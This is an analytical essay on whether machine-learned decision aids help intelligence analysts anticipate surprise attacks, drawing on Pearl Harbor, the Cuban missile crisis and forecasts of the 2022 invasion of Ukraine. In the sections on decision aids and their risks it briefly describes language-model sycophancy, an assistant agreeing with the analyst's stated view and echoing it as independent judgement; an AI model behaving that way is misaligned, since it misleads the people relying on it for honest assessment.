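# Can machine-learned decision aids recognise strategic surprise, or do they amplify it?

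## What strategic surprise is and what decision aids do

A strategic surprise is an attack or other major move by an adversary that catches the victim unprepared for its timing, place or method, or for its happening at all. Well-known examples are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950 and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Governments have intelligence staffs to warn of such attacks. A warning is an analyst's judgement that an adversary may be about to do harm, passed to someone who can act on it.

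Some of these staffs now work with decision aids, software that scores, flags, summarises or forecasts for a person who makes the judgement. Developers fit a machine-learned aid to records of past events, whereas older programs followed rules that experts wrote down. Surprise attacks are rare, their planners hide them, and they often differ from what came before, so it is unclear how such an aid will assess the next one.

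Writers on intelligence disagree about which events count as strategic surprises. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, applies the term broadly to significant, unforeseen events that upset the political status quo, including the COVID-19 pandemic. An article in Small Wars Journal uses a narrow CIA definition that excludes even Pearl Harbor. The article considers the attack only a "tactical" surprise because Washington had known of Japan's ambitions for years and had planned for a Pacific war for decades. Pearl Harbor still qualifies under the definition given above, because the fleet was unprepared for the place and method of the attack.

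### Whether an attack is coming, and when and where

The quarrel over Pearl Harbor rests on a real distinction between strategic and tactical warning. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook that began as a classified handbook by a career US warning analyst, describes strategic warning as the earliest possible judgement that an adversary will probably use force. An analyst may be able to make that judgement weeks or months ahead, and it need not include a date. Tactical warning is notice to a commander that the attackers are already on their way. In the Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a speaker named Copple similarly contrasts knowing that something is coming with knowing what, when and how. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found so little agreement on the terms among US intelligence officers and scholars that he recommends phasing out the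 strategic/tactical pair. It is simpler to distinguish warning that an adversary may attack at all from warning of the hour and place.

A victim can expect an attack without knowing when it will come. Japanese officers in Manchuria watched Soviet forces build up for about seven months in 1944 and 1945, and by July they had correctly concluded that Moscow would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August. They still had no immediate warning when the attack came around midnight on 8 August. In *Strategic Warning*, an article on the problem of timing, Grabo compares this with Korea in June 1950, where American intelligence had not expected an invasion at all. The last North Korean preparations, to the extent that anyone detected them, were mistaken for exercises.

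Grabo argues that evidence of an attack often becomes scarcer as the attack approaches. The large movements of troops and supplies, which are hard to hide, may be complete weeks beforehand, and the remaining steps (staff conferences, the issue of ammunition, the final order) leave little to see. The attacker's timetable is also unreliable. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned date, of which about 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent early.

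### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history from the US National Security Agency (Parker, 2013), reports that navy officials in Washington, Hawaii and Manila knew by late November that war with Japan was imminent, and that Washington sent warnings to its Pacific commanders on 24, 27 and 29 November. But the evidence the Americans had pointed overwhelmingly to the Philippines as the target.

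The historian Roberta Wohlstetter used this case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) to distinguish signals from noise. Signals are information that points to what the adversary will do, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information around them. Scholars of surprise have relied on this distinction ever since.

Several signals pointed towards Hawaii or towards a missing fleet. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the congressional inquiry written by the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, describes a message of 15 November in which Tokyo asked for reports on the "ships in harbor" at Pearl Harbor at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra secrecy. American codebreakers had translated it by 3 December. The Japanese navy usually changed its radio call signs every six months, but on 1 December it changed them only a month after the previous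 change. The next day the US Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer told its commander, Admiral Kimmel, that he had no reliable information on four Japanese carriers.

There was plenty of noise. Japan was also investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama, Manila and elsewhere, so its inquiry about Pearl Harbor did not stand out. A naval intelligence bulletin placed most of the carriers in Japanese home waters, and Kimmel accepted that estimate. American forces had gone through three alerts that year, in June, July and October. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes Wohlstetter's point that, in Washington, these signals competed with a vast number of others from the war in Europe.

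After the attack, anyone could pick out the items that mattered because they knew what had happened, but before it each item was compatible with several outcomes. The harbour reports could have been meant for an attack, for sabotage, or for the routine files of a navy that collected everything. The Central Intelligence Group observes that no high-ranking officer in Washington saw the significance that those reports have in hindsight. The Japanese did not include the harbour plan when they later listed the information their attacking force had used.

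Wohlstetter concluded that the failure came from too many irrelevant materials, not from a lack of relevant ones. Parker's history suggests that some relevant material was also unreadable at the time. Between early September and 4 December, US stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in code systems that nobody was then reading, largely because of a staff shortage. When analysts decrypted and translated the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946, they found references to carriers practising with modified torpedoes against anchored warships, and to elaborate arrangements for refuelling at sea. Parker thinks these messages would have exposed the strike force and its kind of target. He too is selecting evidence with hindsight, but that evidence separates two problems that Wohlstetter's conclusion treats as one. Analysts may fail to recognise a signal they can read, or they may never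 receive it in readable form. Software that helps with one problem may not help with the other.

### Conceptions and indicator lists

Analysts read each report through a conception, a settled belief about the adversary's intentions. The term became common after the surprise of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. People can hold such a belief even when they have been aware of the danger. Kimmel wrote in February 1941 that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, and in March two air commanders in Hawaii prepared an estimate in which they foresaw an air attack without prior warning. Yet by December the prevailing estimate was that Hawaii was safe from air attack. On the evening of 6 December, an assistant intelligence officer brought the army commander, General Short, the transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan had asked about flights, searchlights and ships at Pearl Harbor.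 Short and his intelligence chief saw nothing in it to get excited about, and suggested that the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

A conception can even lead analysts to treat an absence of evidence as reassurance. In October 1950 American analysts believed that if China meant to enter the Korean War, it would do so before North Korea had lost most of its territory. Grabo recounts that as weeks passed without Chinese troops appearing, the US warning committee recorded an increasing probability that China had decided against open intervention. Within a week of that assessment, UN forces were in contact with Chinese units.

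Still, analysts could not do their work without expectations. They constantly judge, often without writing it down, that an adversary will go on behaving as it has. This judgement is usually correct, as Grabo points out, but it causes trouble on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

Indicator lists are the older remedy. From about 1948, US agencies listed the steps an enemy would or might take before going to war, then watched for them. In Grabo's usage, an indicator is a step analysts expect, such as a call-up of reservists, and an indication is information that someone is taking it. The compilers draw on what any army must do before it fights, the particular state's doctrine, and how that state behaved in its most recent crisis. They then break each broad heading into observable items, so "mobilization of manpower" may become a dozen items.

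Grabo acknowledges that even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the steps on these lists, and that collectors will see even fewer. Each crisis also produces steps that nobody had listed. Attempts to sort indicators into early and late ones did not work well because preparation times varied. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in May, whereas the preparations against Hungary in 1956 took only days. An indicator list is in effect a model of the adversary that experts build by hand, largely from past cases, and a machine-learned aid has much of the same difficulty.

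### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any warning system, human or automatic, can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | An attack follows | No attack follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

Before anyone can fill in the table, they have to specify the event, place and period. The American warnings of November 1941, for example, count as a hit if the event is "war with Japan" but as a miss if it is "air attack on Hawaii". Ikani objects to dividing warnings into successes and failures, and proposes grading separately how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning travelled through the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were. That is a better way to judge an entire warning process, but the table remains useful for comparing what an aid does across many cases.

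They can mislead even there, because the attacker influences the outcome. In the winter of 1939–40 Colonel Hans Oster, a senior German counterintelligence officer, told the Dutch of nearly every date on which Hitler planned to attack them. Hitler is said to have postponed the western offensive 29 times. In the table, Oster's warnings of the postponed attacks count as false alarms, although his information was genuine. When he gave a week's notice of the real date, 10 May 1940, the Dutch did not alert their forces. A warning would also count as a false alarm if it led the victim to prepare and so persuaded the attacker to give up.

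### Three kinds of decision aid

A forecasting model estimates the probability or scale of a future event, such as an outbreak of war. It is trained on a large table of past cases. Each row might describe one country in one month, with columns for recent deaths in fighting, the type of government, the state of the economy and the number of hostile incidents in the news. The last column records whether war followed, and training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those values. Given a row for the present month, the model returns a figure, such as a 3 per cent chance of war within the year. Developers often check the model with a hindcast, in which it forecasts a past event using only information available beforehand. A request for berthing reports would affect the forecast only if someone had included a column for it.

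An anomaly detector works without examples of the event that people fear. Developers train it on a long record of ordinary activity, such as ship movements, radio traffic or the number of vehicles at a barracks in satellite images. It learns a baseline, the level or pattern it treats as normal, and outputs a score or flag for any departure from it. For example, it could flag the early change of Japanese call signs, which came after one month instead of the usual six. The flag would not explain the change, which could equally have preceded an exercise.

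The third kind, the language-model assistant, handles text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. An analyst supplies reports and a question, and the assistant returns a translation, a summary, a list of possible explanations, a draft assessment or, if asked, a probability. In 1941 its most obvious use would have been to translate a backlog of decoded messages. The answer depends partly on how the analyst words the question, and language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated view.

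All three depend on some resemblance between past and present. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Human analysts in Hawaii had a similar problem in November 1941. According to Parker, they had learned to identify individual Japanese carriers from the call signs and addresses on messages they could not read. Then the Japanese navy changed its procedures and stopped addressing individual units openly, and the analysts lost track of the carrier fleet. A model trained on the October traffic would have faced the same change.

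Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which an aid raises an alarm. Suppose an aid rates each week from 0 to 100, a real attack would score 70, and a large exercise scores 65. With a threshold of 90, the aid would miss the attack, but with a threshold of 60 it would raise an alarm for the attack and for every such exercise. Human analysts make a similar choice when they decide whether to alert a superior or wait for more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats that choice as a formal decision that depends on the signals so far, the prior probabilities of the possible scenarios and the way the crisis is developing. Those prior probabilities start from the base rate, which is how often such an attack happens in the period or group considered, before anyone weighs the particular evidence. Where the base rate is very low, even an accurate aid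 may raise mostly false alarms.

### How an aid could make surprise worse

A decision aid could play down or omit an unusual signal. A forecasting model may give war a low probability because nothing similar preceded the wars in its training data, and a summary may leave out the one odd report among hundreds of ordinary ones. An analyst who would otherwise have worried may then relax. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its failure to raise an alert, over other evidence.

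A decision aid could also strengthen a belief that analysts already hold. If the reports given to a language-model assistant come from people who share that belief, its summary may repeat the belief in a form that looks like an independent opinion. Sycophancy would add to the effect when the analyst's question contains the expected answer.

An aid could also raise so many false alarms that its users stop responding, as the Dutch did with a human source whose information was excellent. Raising the alarm threshold would prevent some false alarms, but the aid might then miss an attack.

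Despite these dangers, software might detect what tired or convinced people overlook, and process the messages they have no time to read. The question is whether a machine-learned aid makes it more or less likely that someone recognises the danger in time when an attack resembles neither the analysts' expectations nor the training data.

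## The view that aids can catch what analysts dismiss

Some people who build warning software, or advise governments on it, expect it to make surprise less likely. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) make a detailed case for this in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for two research bodies, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of literature and interviewed officials, academics and companies.

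### From too much material to unconsidered scenarios

The argument starts from the limits of human analysts. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe people who are short of time, work from partial data and may be "wedded to existing mental models". An analyst can misread a report, wrongly distrust its source, or miss relevant data because they do not know that anyone collects it.

Software can search far more material than any staff could read. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, describes a 2019 operation in which Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, searched mostly internet and dark-web data for Chinese fentanyl traffickers. The search found twice as many companies in illegal or suspicious trade as human-only analysis had, and 400 per cent more people. Bajak does not report how many of the additional names were correct. Traffickers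 also do business continuously, whereas the planners of a surprise attack may leave few traces.

Reading more reports may not help when the evidence in them is poor. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, the former defence intelligence officer Zachery Tyson Brown doubts that generative AI suits questions that must be answered from incomplete and contradictory fragments. Language models have improved greatly since then, but they still cannot draw on information that nobody collected.

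British and American agencies concentrate on a few adversaries, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An aid could monitor those countries around the clock, but Balakrishnan and colleagues also want one to watch places that few analysts follow, so that managers can move staff when something unusual happens there. They add that analysts would not have to choose the indicators in advance, because a model could find which variables in the data precede trouble. This would improve on the hand-built indicator lists, which could not include a step that nobody had thought of.

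Software also has no career that depends on last year's estimate, so an anomaly detector gives a troop movement the same score whether or not it would embarrass a senior analyst. The CIA has used a modest version of this idea. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis there, told Bajak that programs alerted analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. The alerts could not describe the event for secrecy reasons, so analysts had to come in to find out what had happened.

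After such an alert, the analyst must still work out what the anomaly means, which is hard when it contradicts an established belief. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore propose using a language model to suggest scenarios, including some that nobody had considered, and to help analysts test them. In 1941, for example, an assistant might have listed an air raid among the possible reasons for Japan's interest in ships at Pearl Harbor. Officers could still have thought a raid unlikely, but they would have had to reject it explicitly.

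### Three classes of model

Balakrishnan and colleagues sort the existing models of political events into three classes, with very different time windows.

Risk models give each country a score for political instability, often displayed as a heat map, and some vendors claim to forecast two years ahead. The scores can be obvious. Few policymakers need a model to know that Denmark will probably be more stable than Niger. Some of the experts interviewed also thought that people on the ground could identify the risk of a new conflict more efficiently than the models.

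Outcome models use polls and economic data to forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election. The report's summary table lists their forecasting window as months, but according to its text, they tend to work over weeks because they are sensitive to changes in their inputs.

Location models combine satellite images with social media and news to estimate where something will happen, such as where troops may go next. Their forecasts reach days to weeks ahead, often a week or less. Developers currently apply them to small areas of obvious interest, such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

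The case for using decision aids to watch neglected regions is therefore incomplete. Risk scores cover the whole world but are too vague to prompt an alert about a particular attack. Location models are more precise, but they only cover areas that someone has already chosen.

### What the report concedes

Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that in April 2025 no AI system could "reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints". They give two main reasons.

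One problem is scarce data. Wars and coups are rare, and the people who recorded them did so unsystematically, without model training in mind. The report contrasts this with weather forecasting, where even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that forecasters know well. Rare political events are less regular, and in some regions nobody may be gathering the data.

The other reason is that individuals are hard to predict. A leader may act on impulse, seize a sudden opportunity or deceive everyone about a plan. A crisis can also start with someone no agency would think to track, such as the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. The report therefore settles for tracking the "tinder and the kindling", the conditions for a crisis, without predicting when one will start. That would give warning of an attack but not its timing, which is still more than American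 intelligence had in Korea in June 1950.

The concession may already be somewhat out of date. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that AI had become able within the previous year to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. That is a substantial change from what the report's interviewees had seen in late 2024. But a good average across many kinds of event could hide poor results on surprise attacks. The records of models built to forecast conflict, which a later section examines, are a more direct test.

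### The three-phase programme

Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend a large joint programme for the United States and Britain to overcome these problems. They think most of the technical difficulty lies in the agencies' data rather than in AI research.

Phase 1 would collect and standardise that data. Existing collections hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, and the report calls for tens of thousands of conflict and instability events, each with its background conditions, trends, triggers and tipping points. The sources would include stock indices, radio emissions, dating-app data that reveals where troops are, and records of leaders' beliefs and habits of reasoning. There have not been tens of thousands of strategic surprises, so most of the events would have to be lesser ones such as protests and coups. The plan therefore depends on those events being informative about surprise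 attacks.

In phase 2, companies and government agencies would build many separate models with different methods and different levels of access to secrets. Analysts would compare the outputs and treat them as one more source of information. They would also have to correct for current systems' tendency to predict repeats of the events they were trained on. One proposed check is a hindcast of the September 11 attacks, Pearl Harbor or the Arab Spring. According to the report, the models need not be accurate at this stage as long as they are thought-provoking. That standard may be reasonable for a brainstorming tool, but it is lenient for a tool that raises alarms, because analysts have to spend time on each alarm.

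Phase 3 would combine everything in one simulation. Operators would run it thousands of times, adding computer-generated cases to the historical ones, to explore how a war might start. This would require a theory that explains conflict as reliably as physics explains atoms, which the report calls a standard model of conflict, but no such theory exists. The report estimates, by analogy with new US military space organisations, that phase 2 alone could need 1,200 to 1,300 people and $240 million to $460 million a year, after start-up costs of $220 million to $560 million.

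### The reported forecast of the invasion of Ukraine

The report cites two deployed systems as evidence that such an investment could be worthwhile. For the better known, Rhombus Power's, it relies on an Associated Press article by Bajak. According to Bajak, Rhombus forecast the invasion with 80 per cent certainty about four months ahead, for an unnamed US government client. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, so the forecast would date from about late October 2021. Bajak gives no source for the 80 per cent figure, and does not state what period it covered or what the system had forecast in earlier crises.

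Anshu Roy, the company's chief executive, explained the method in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). The system, called Guardian, detected unusual activity at some strategically important places. It then used open sources to identify the people who mattered there and examine their purchases, including local business transactions where Russian forces were based. Roy said that once someone had interpreted the results in context, they showed people doing what one does when "preparing for the long haul". If his account is accurate, Guardian worked much as supporters of aids envisage, by detecting anomalies and directing human attention to them. The purchases would also have been useful evidence, because a government that is only bluffing has less need to prepare for a long stay.

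But Roy sells the system, and other prominent endorsements come from people with ties to the company. In *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023) wrote that AI helped American analysts predict the invasion months ahead. She did not name the system, but she disclosed there that she advises Rhombus. The retired general Stanley McChrystal, who praised this kind of forecasting in The National, also advises the company. Some later accounts are more emphatic but add no evidence. *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?*, which promotes a policy brief on AI and security, repeats the figures for Ukraine as an example of "staggering precision". None of these accounts reproduces the original forecast.

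Even if the forecast was as described, one hit reveals little about a system's accuracy. Suppose a system put the chance of invasion at 80 per cent in each of ten crises, and only one ended in invasion. If its probabilities were accurate, about eight would have. The company could still truthfully advertise the one it got right. An obvious check on Rhombus is to compare its October forecast with the probability its system gave in the spring of 2021, when Russia massed forces near Ukraine for a snap exercise and did not launch a full-scale invasion. A low probability in the spring and a high one in October would be impressive, whereas two high ones would suggest that the system reacts to any build-up. Bajak also mentions Rhombus's alerts about North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations, but he does not report how many were false alarms or how many launches the system missed.

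When enough systems make forecasts, one can be right by chance. Çıtak (2026) reports in *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* that the Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots what date Iran would be struck. Grok answered 28 February, ChatGPT 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March and Claude 7 or 8 March. The strikes came on 28 February, and Grok's answer made the headline. Because the four guesses were all different and spread over little more than a week, one correct answer is weak evidence that Grok had information the others lacked.

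Hindsight can also make an aid seem to have given a warning. The National reports that in April 2023 Conflict Forecast, a project that analyses news articles, registered a surge of military talk in Russian media. After the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in June, a researcher on the project thought the surge might have signalled the mutiny. But Russia was at war at the time, so military talk could have increased for many reasons. Similarly, the meaning of the reports on ships in Pearl Harbor seemed clear only afterwards.

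### Human analysts warned of the same invasion

American and British intelligence also foresaw the attack on Ukraine. From November 2021 officials in Washington and London publicly described the growing threat, and the CIA's director, William Burns, travelled to Moscow that month to meet Vladimir Putin. In December an unnamed US official said Russia was planning an offensive as early as the start of 2022, with 100 battalion tactical groups and an estimated 175,000 personnel. Rhombus's forecast, if it dates from October, came before most of these public statements, but governments usually reach such judgements privately before announcing them.

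In Washington and London, then, software did not catch something analysts had dismissed. AI may have contributed to the American analysts' success, as Flournoy claims, but she does not say what it added or whether they would have reached the same conclusion without it.

Ukraine's leaders and French defence intelligence, by contrast, believed until the attack began that Russia was bluffing or would not dare. They are a better test of the view because their conception turned out to be wrong. They already knew about the build-up by then, since massed armour is hard to hide from satellites and social media. The disagreement was about what Putin intended to do with it. Kyiv and Paris would have learned little from another alert about unusual troop movements. Evidence of preparations too costly for a bluff might have helped more, but there is no report that Rhombus's findings reached either government.

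### Raven Sentry

The report's other success is Raven Sentry, a US military tool that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. According to *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?*, its inputs included the mood of social media posts and satellite images taken at night. Gradient Consulting, which works for Rhombus, writes in a notice about The Economist's article on the tool that Rhombus built it, so this example is not independent of the Ukrainian one.

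Raven Sentry's task was also easier because the Taliban attacked repeatedly over many years, so developers could learn from past attacks and soon check new predictions. Success there would support using location models in a continuing war, but it would be weaker evidence that they can predict the first attack by an adversary that has been at peace.

### Are generative models less biased than analysts?

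An aid that only processed more reports would not have settled the argument over Putin's intentions, so the case for such aids depends largely on whether software is less attached to existing beliefs than people are. Balakrishnan and colleagues state that generative AI "is less susceptible to the same cognitive biases of humans". The sentence's only footnote cites a paper by Farquhar and others on hallucinations, the fluent but invented statements that language models sometimes produce. Its method is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning, since wide variation suggests invention. The paper does not compare models with people, and its method would not catch a model that gave the same biased answer every time.

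But the report also warns that many existing tools rely on incomplete or outdated information "that can reinforce analyst biases", and it recommends using several models built in different ways, partly to reduce bias.

Some practitioners also hold this view. McChrystal told The National that AI would help analysts reduce their biases. In the same article, Henry Wilkinson of the risk consultancy Dragonfly suggested that conflict-prediction programs would probably have assessed the Arab countries more objectively before the uprisings than many experienced experts did. Both statements are opinions about what software could do, and Wilkinson was describing a forecast that nobody made at the time.

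The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that AI might widen the range of options and so counter anchoring (fixating on the first option) and recency bias (favouring the latest information). But it might also encourage groupthink if decision-makers trust the system too much. This argument also has no experiment behind it.

A language model may differ from an analyst because it does not get tired or worry about promotion. But it was trained on text that includes people's mistaken assumptions about adversaries, and it may simply repeat the view of the analyst using it. A fair comparison would give analysts and models the same file and the same initial estimate, then add contrary evidence and measure how far each revised the estimate. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite no such study.

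## The view that aids carry the past's assumptions forward

Critics of decision aids doubt that a system trained on past data can free analysts from the past's assumptions. Joel Brenner, who ran US counterintelligence policy under three directors of national intelligence, makes the fullest case. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasts but will not eliminate strategic surprise. He restates the argument in a shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

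Brenner wants agencies to adopt AI as fast as possible, and he argues mainly against the belief that it could replace human judgement. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not propose replacing it, but several of Brenner's arguments also apply to an aid that only advises an analyst.

### Missing and false data

Agencies often lack the data they need about an adversary, even when they have plenty of other material. Brenner cites North Korea as a country that is still hard to spy on. Laws and secrecy rules keep some information out of systems that could use it, and adversaries plant false information. Developers can generate synthetic data, which are artificial records with the statistical properties of real ones, but these records also imitate the past. This is a problem for the simulation that Balakrishnan and colleagues propose.

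Brenner's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping far more weapons to Cuba. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites for surface-to-air missiles, the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared an international uproar if the United States lost another U-2. Holland (2005) recounts in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that officials met on 10 September and replaced a planned flight over the island with four more limited ones. Two stayed over international waters, and two crossed only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also cancelled any flight if forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud, so the four flights were not finished until 7 October.

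Meanwhile, Soviet troops brought ballistic missiles to San Cristóbal, in western Cuba. Nobody had photographed the area for 45 days when a U-2 flew over it on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Analysts identified the missiles the next day. None yet seemed ready to fire, so the Soviet surprise was incomplete.

The photographs were missing because the planners had drawn the new routes to avoid known air-defence sites, so the Soviet build-up itself reduced what the Americans could see of it. A model trained on photographs of Cuba would have had no recent data on San Cristóbal. If its developers had treated a lack of sightings as a sign of calm, its risk score for the area could have fallen.

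Some of the other evidence was false. Heitchue (2022) describes how Soviet planners hid the destination from their own units and issued winter clothing to some of them. Accurate reports about that clothing would have pointed an aid to the wrong climate.

### The estimate of 19 September 1962

Brenner writes that the United States did not fly U-2s over Cuba for 38 days, and that CIA analysts, lacking photographs, wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there. In Holland's account, however, flights continued on restricted routes, and recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal only on 17 and 18 September. The analysts issued their estimate on the 19th, so even unrestricted flights would hardly have corrected it in time. The gap in photography delayed the missiles' discovery, but it does not explain the estimate.

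In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They recognised that Moscow would gain a considerable military advantage from placing medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Cuba. But they thought a submarine base more likely, and judged that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

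Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimate, explains in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles and therefore turned to precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and the analysts assumed that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. They thought it very unlikely that such leaders would take so great a risk there. Kent recalled that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative".

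Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds no sign that anyone tested the assumption about Moscow's understanding. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that the United States would invade Cuba and expected working missiles to prevent it. The danger of American intervention, which the analysts had counted as a deterrent, was to him a reason to send the missiles.

Kent denied that the analysts had neglected evidence. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand items of information in the six months before the discovery, and the CIA's inspector general later linked eight of them to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Cuba is therefore a better test of reasoning from precedent than Pearl Harbor, where analysts had more signals to misread.

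The CIA's director, John McCone, was almost a novice in intelligence, but he disagreed with the analysts because he started from what Moscow stood to gain rather than what it had done before. From 10 August he warned colleagues that the Soviets might place offensive missiles in Cuba, since they were behind in nuclear missiles and would want to catch up. He also suspected that the air defences were there to stop U-2s from seeing something. He was partly wrong about this; according to Holland, the Soviets intended them as protection against air attack.

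### Continuity in estimates that failed

In December 1983 the CIA director's Senior Review Panel completed a study of the judgements that had preceded major intelligence failures. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, quotes its findings. Each failure involved a break with history and an outcome that had at first seemed unlikely. In such cases, the panel wrote, continuity and precedent were of "marginal, if not counterproductive value". Analysts had no method for dealing with improbable outcomes, and nobody required them to examine the less likely ones. Their habit of forecasting a single outcome reinforced their preference for continuity.

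The panel also found that analysts let early judgements influence later ones even after contrary evidence had arrived. Kent's account of his own rules shows how this could happen. His board would reopen an estimate only if the new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant departure from the old one, because it could not rewrite everything daily. Software could help, because it can rescore a situation after every report with little effort.

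The panel studied only failures, so its findings do not show how often a preference for continuity gives the right answer. Kent mentions hundreds of correct formal estimates. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have a good average record but miss every surprise.

### Why training on average error favours the common case

The usual machine-learning methods can produce such a forecaster. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the past cases. Suppose an attack followed in two of 1,000 cases. A model that always predicts "no attack" makes two errors, while one that predicts both attacks but also raises ten false alarms makes ten. If all errors count equally, training will favour the first model, although most governments would prefer the second.

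Many forecasting models return a probability instead of a yes or no. If the 1,000 rows look alike to the model, it has to give them all the same probability, *p*. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an attack and 0 for none. The average is then

0.002(1 − *p*)² + 0.998*p*²

where the first term comes from the two attacks and the second from the 998 quiet cases. The total is smallest when *p* is 0.002, which is simply the base rate. That forecast is accurate on average, but it does not help anyone to pick out the two attacks. For that, the model needs a column in which they differ from the other rows. Two cases add so little to the average that training may not find the difference, or may settle on a coincidence.

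Developers can change how the models compare by giving some errors more weight. If a missed attack counts as much as 100 false alarms, the model that never warns has a penalty of 200 and the other model has a penalty of 10. Someone has to choose that ratio, and the weighting helps only with attacks that resemble the ones in the table.

A new kind of attack involves distribution shift, meaning that the data differ from those the model was trained on. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, compare training to fitting a curve through scattered points. Where the points are close together, the curve stays near the truth. In a wide gap, many different curves fit the points equally well, and training may produce one that is far from the truth. The model still returns an answer there, and an ordinary model gives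 no indication that the answer is unreliable.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated air mission in which a program has learned to fly a jet past missile launchers whose range never changes. When the range increases, the enemy shoots the jet down. The program does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft to be destroyed. This example illustrates the danger but does not measure how common it is. A later section examines how well models of conflict have performed on new wars.

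### A model of Soviet behaviour in 1962

Suppose that in September 1962 the CIA had trained a model on 20 Soviet programmes of military aid to friendly states. None of the 20 would have been comparable to placing strategic missiles in Cuba, because as far as American analysts knew, the Soviets had never done anything like it. A model that fitted the data exactly would have put the probability at zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a correction for small samples that adds one imaginary case of each outcome, would have put it at 1 in 22, or about 5 per cent. Either estimate would have supported the analysts' view that the missiles were unlikely.

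More detail might not have helped. McCone took the air-defence missiles as a clue, but the Soviet Union had already sent the same type to other client states. In the model's table, the missiles would have looked like routine Soviet aid.

A forecast of 5 per cent would not have been absurd, and a single event cannot prove it wrong. But an official who already believed in Soviet caution could easily have read it as confirmation.

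### Reactions and agreement

Brenner also argues that political forecasting will remain less accurate than weather forecasting because governments react to one another. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain, but a state that prepares for an attack may cause its adversary to cancel, delay or change the plan. He cites Handel's paradox, that a very risky attack seems unlikely to the victim and so becomes less risky for the attacker. An aid could reduce the attacker's risk in this way if its low score for a daring attack led the defender to relax.

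This argument applies more strongly to long-range forecasts than to short-range ones, and Brenner accepts that AI could add hours or days to warning times. It is also weaker when the forecast is secret, because an adversary who does not know of the forecast can react only to what the defender does about it.

Brenner expects rival AI systems to disagree, and claims that if they reached a consensus within a government, surprise would become more likely. Whether it would depends on why they agree. Suppose five aids each miss one attack in five. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same attack only about three times in 10,000. But if they learned from the same records and have the same blind spots, all five could miss the same one attack in five. Users would see the same unanimous answer whether or not the misses were independent.

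Kent describes how the Cuban estimate passed through at least eight stages of preparation and review, but the reviewers relied on the same Soviet precedents. Building several models with different methods, as Balakrishnan and colleagues propose, would therefore offer limited protection if all the models learned from the same history.

### Replies from the supporters of aids

Supporters can reply that the analysts of 1962 made their mistake without any model. Cuba shows the weakness of reasoning from precedent, but not that software would have done worse than people. Analysts could not simply have assumed the worst either. Kent warned that if they did so routinely, officials would stop listening or might make a drastically wrong decision. An aid would have added to the harm only if it had made the prevailing view more persuasive, for example by attaching a precise number to it, or had led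 officials to give less attention to a dissenter such as McCone.

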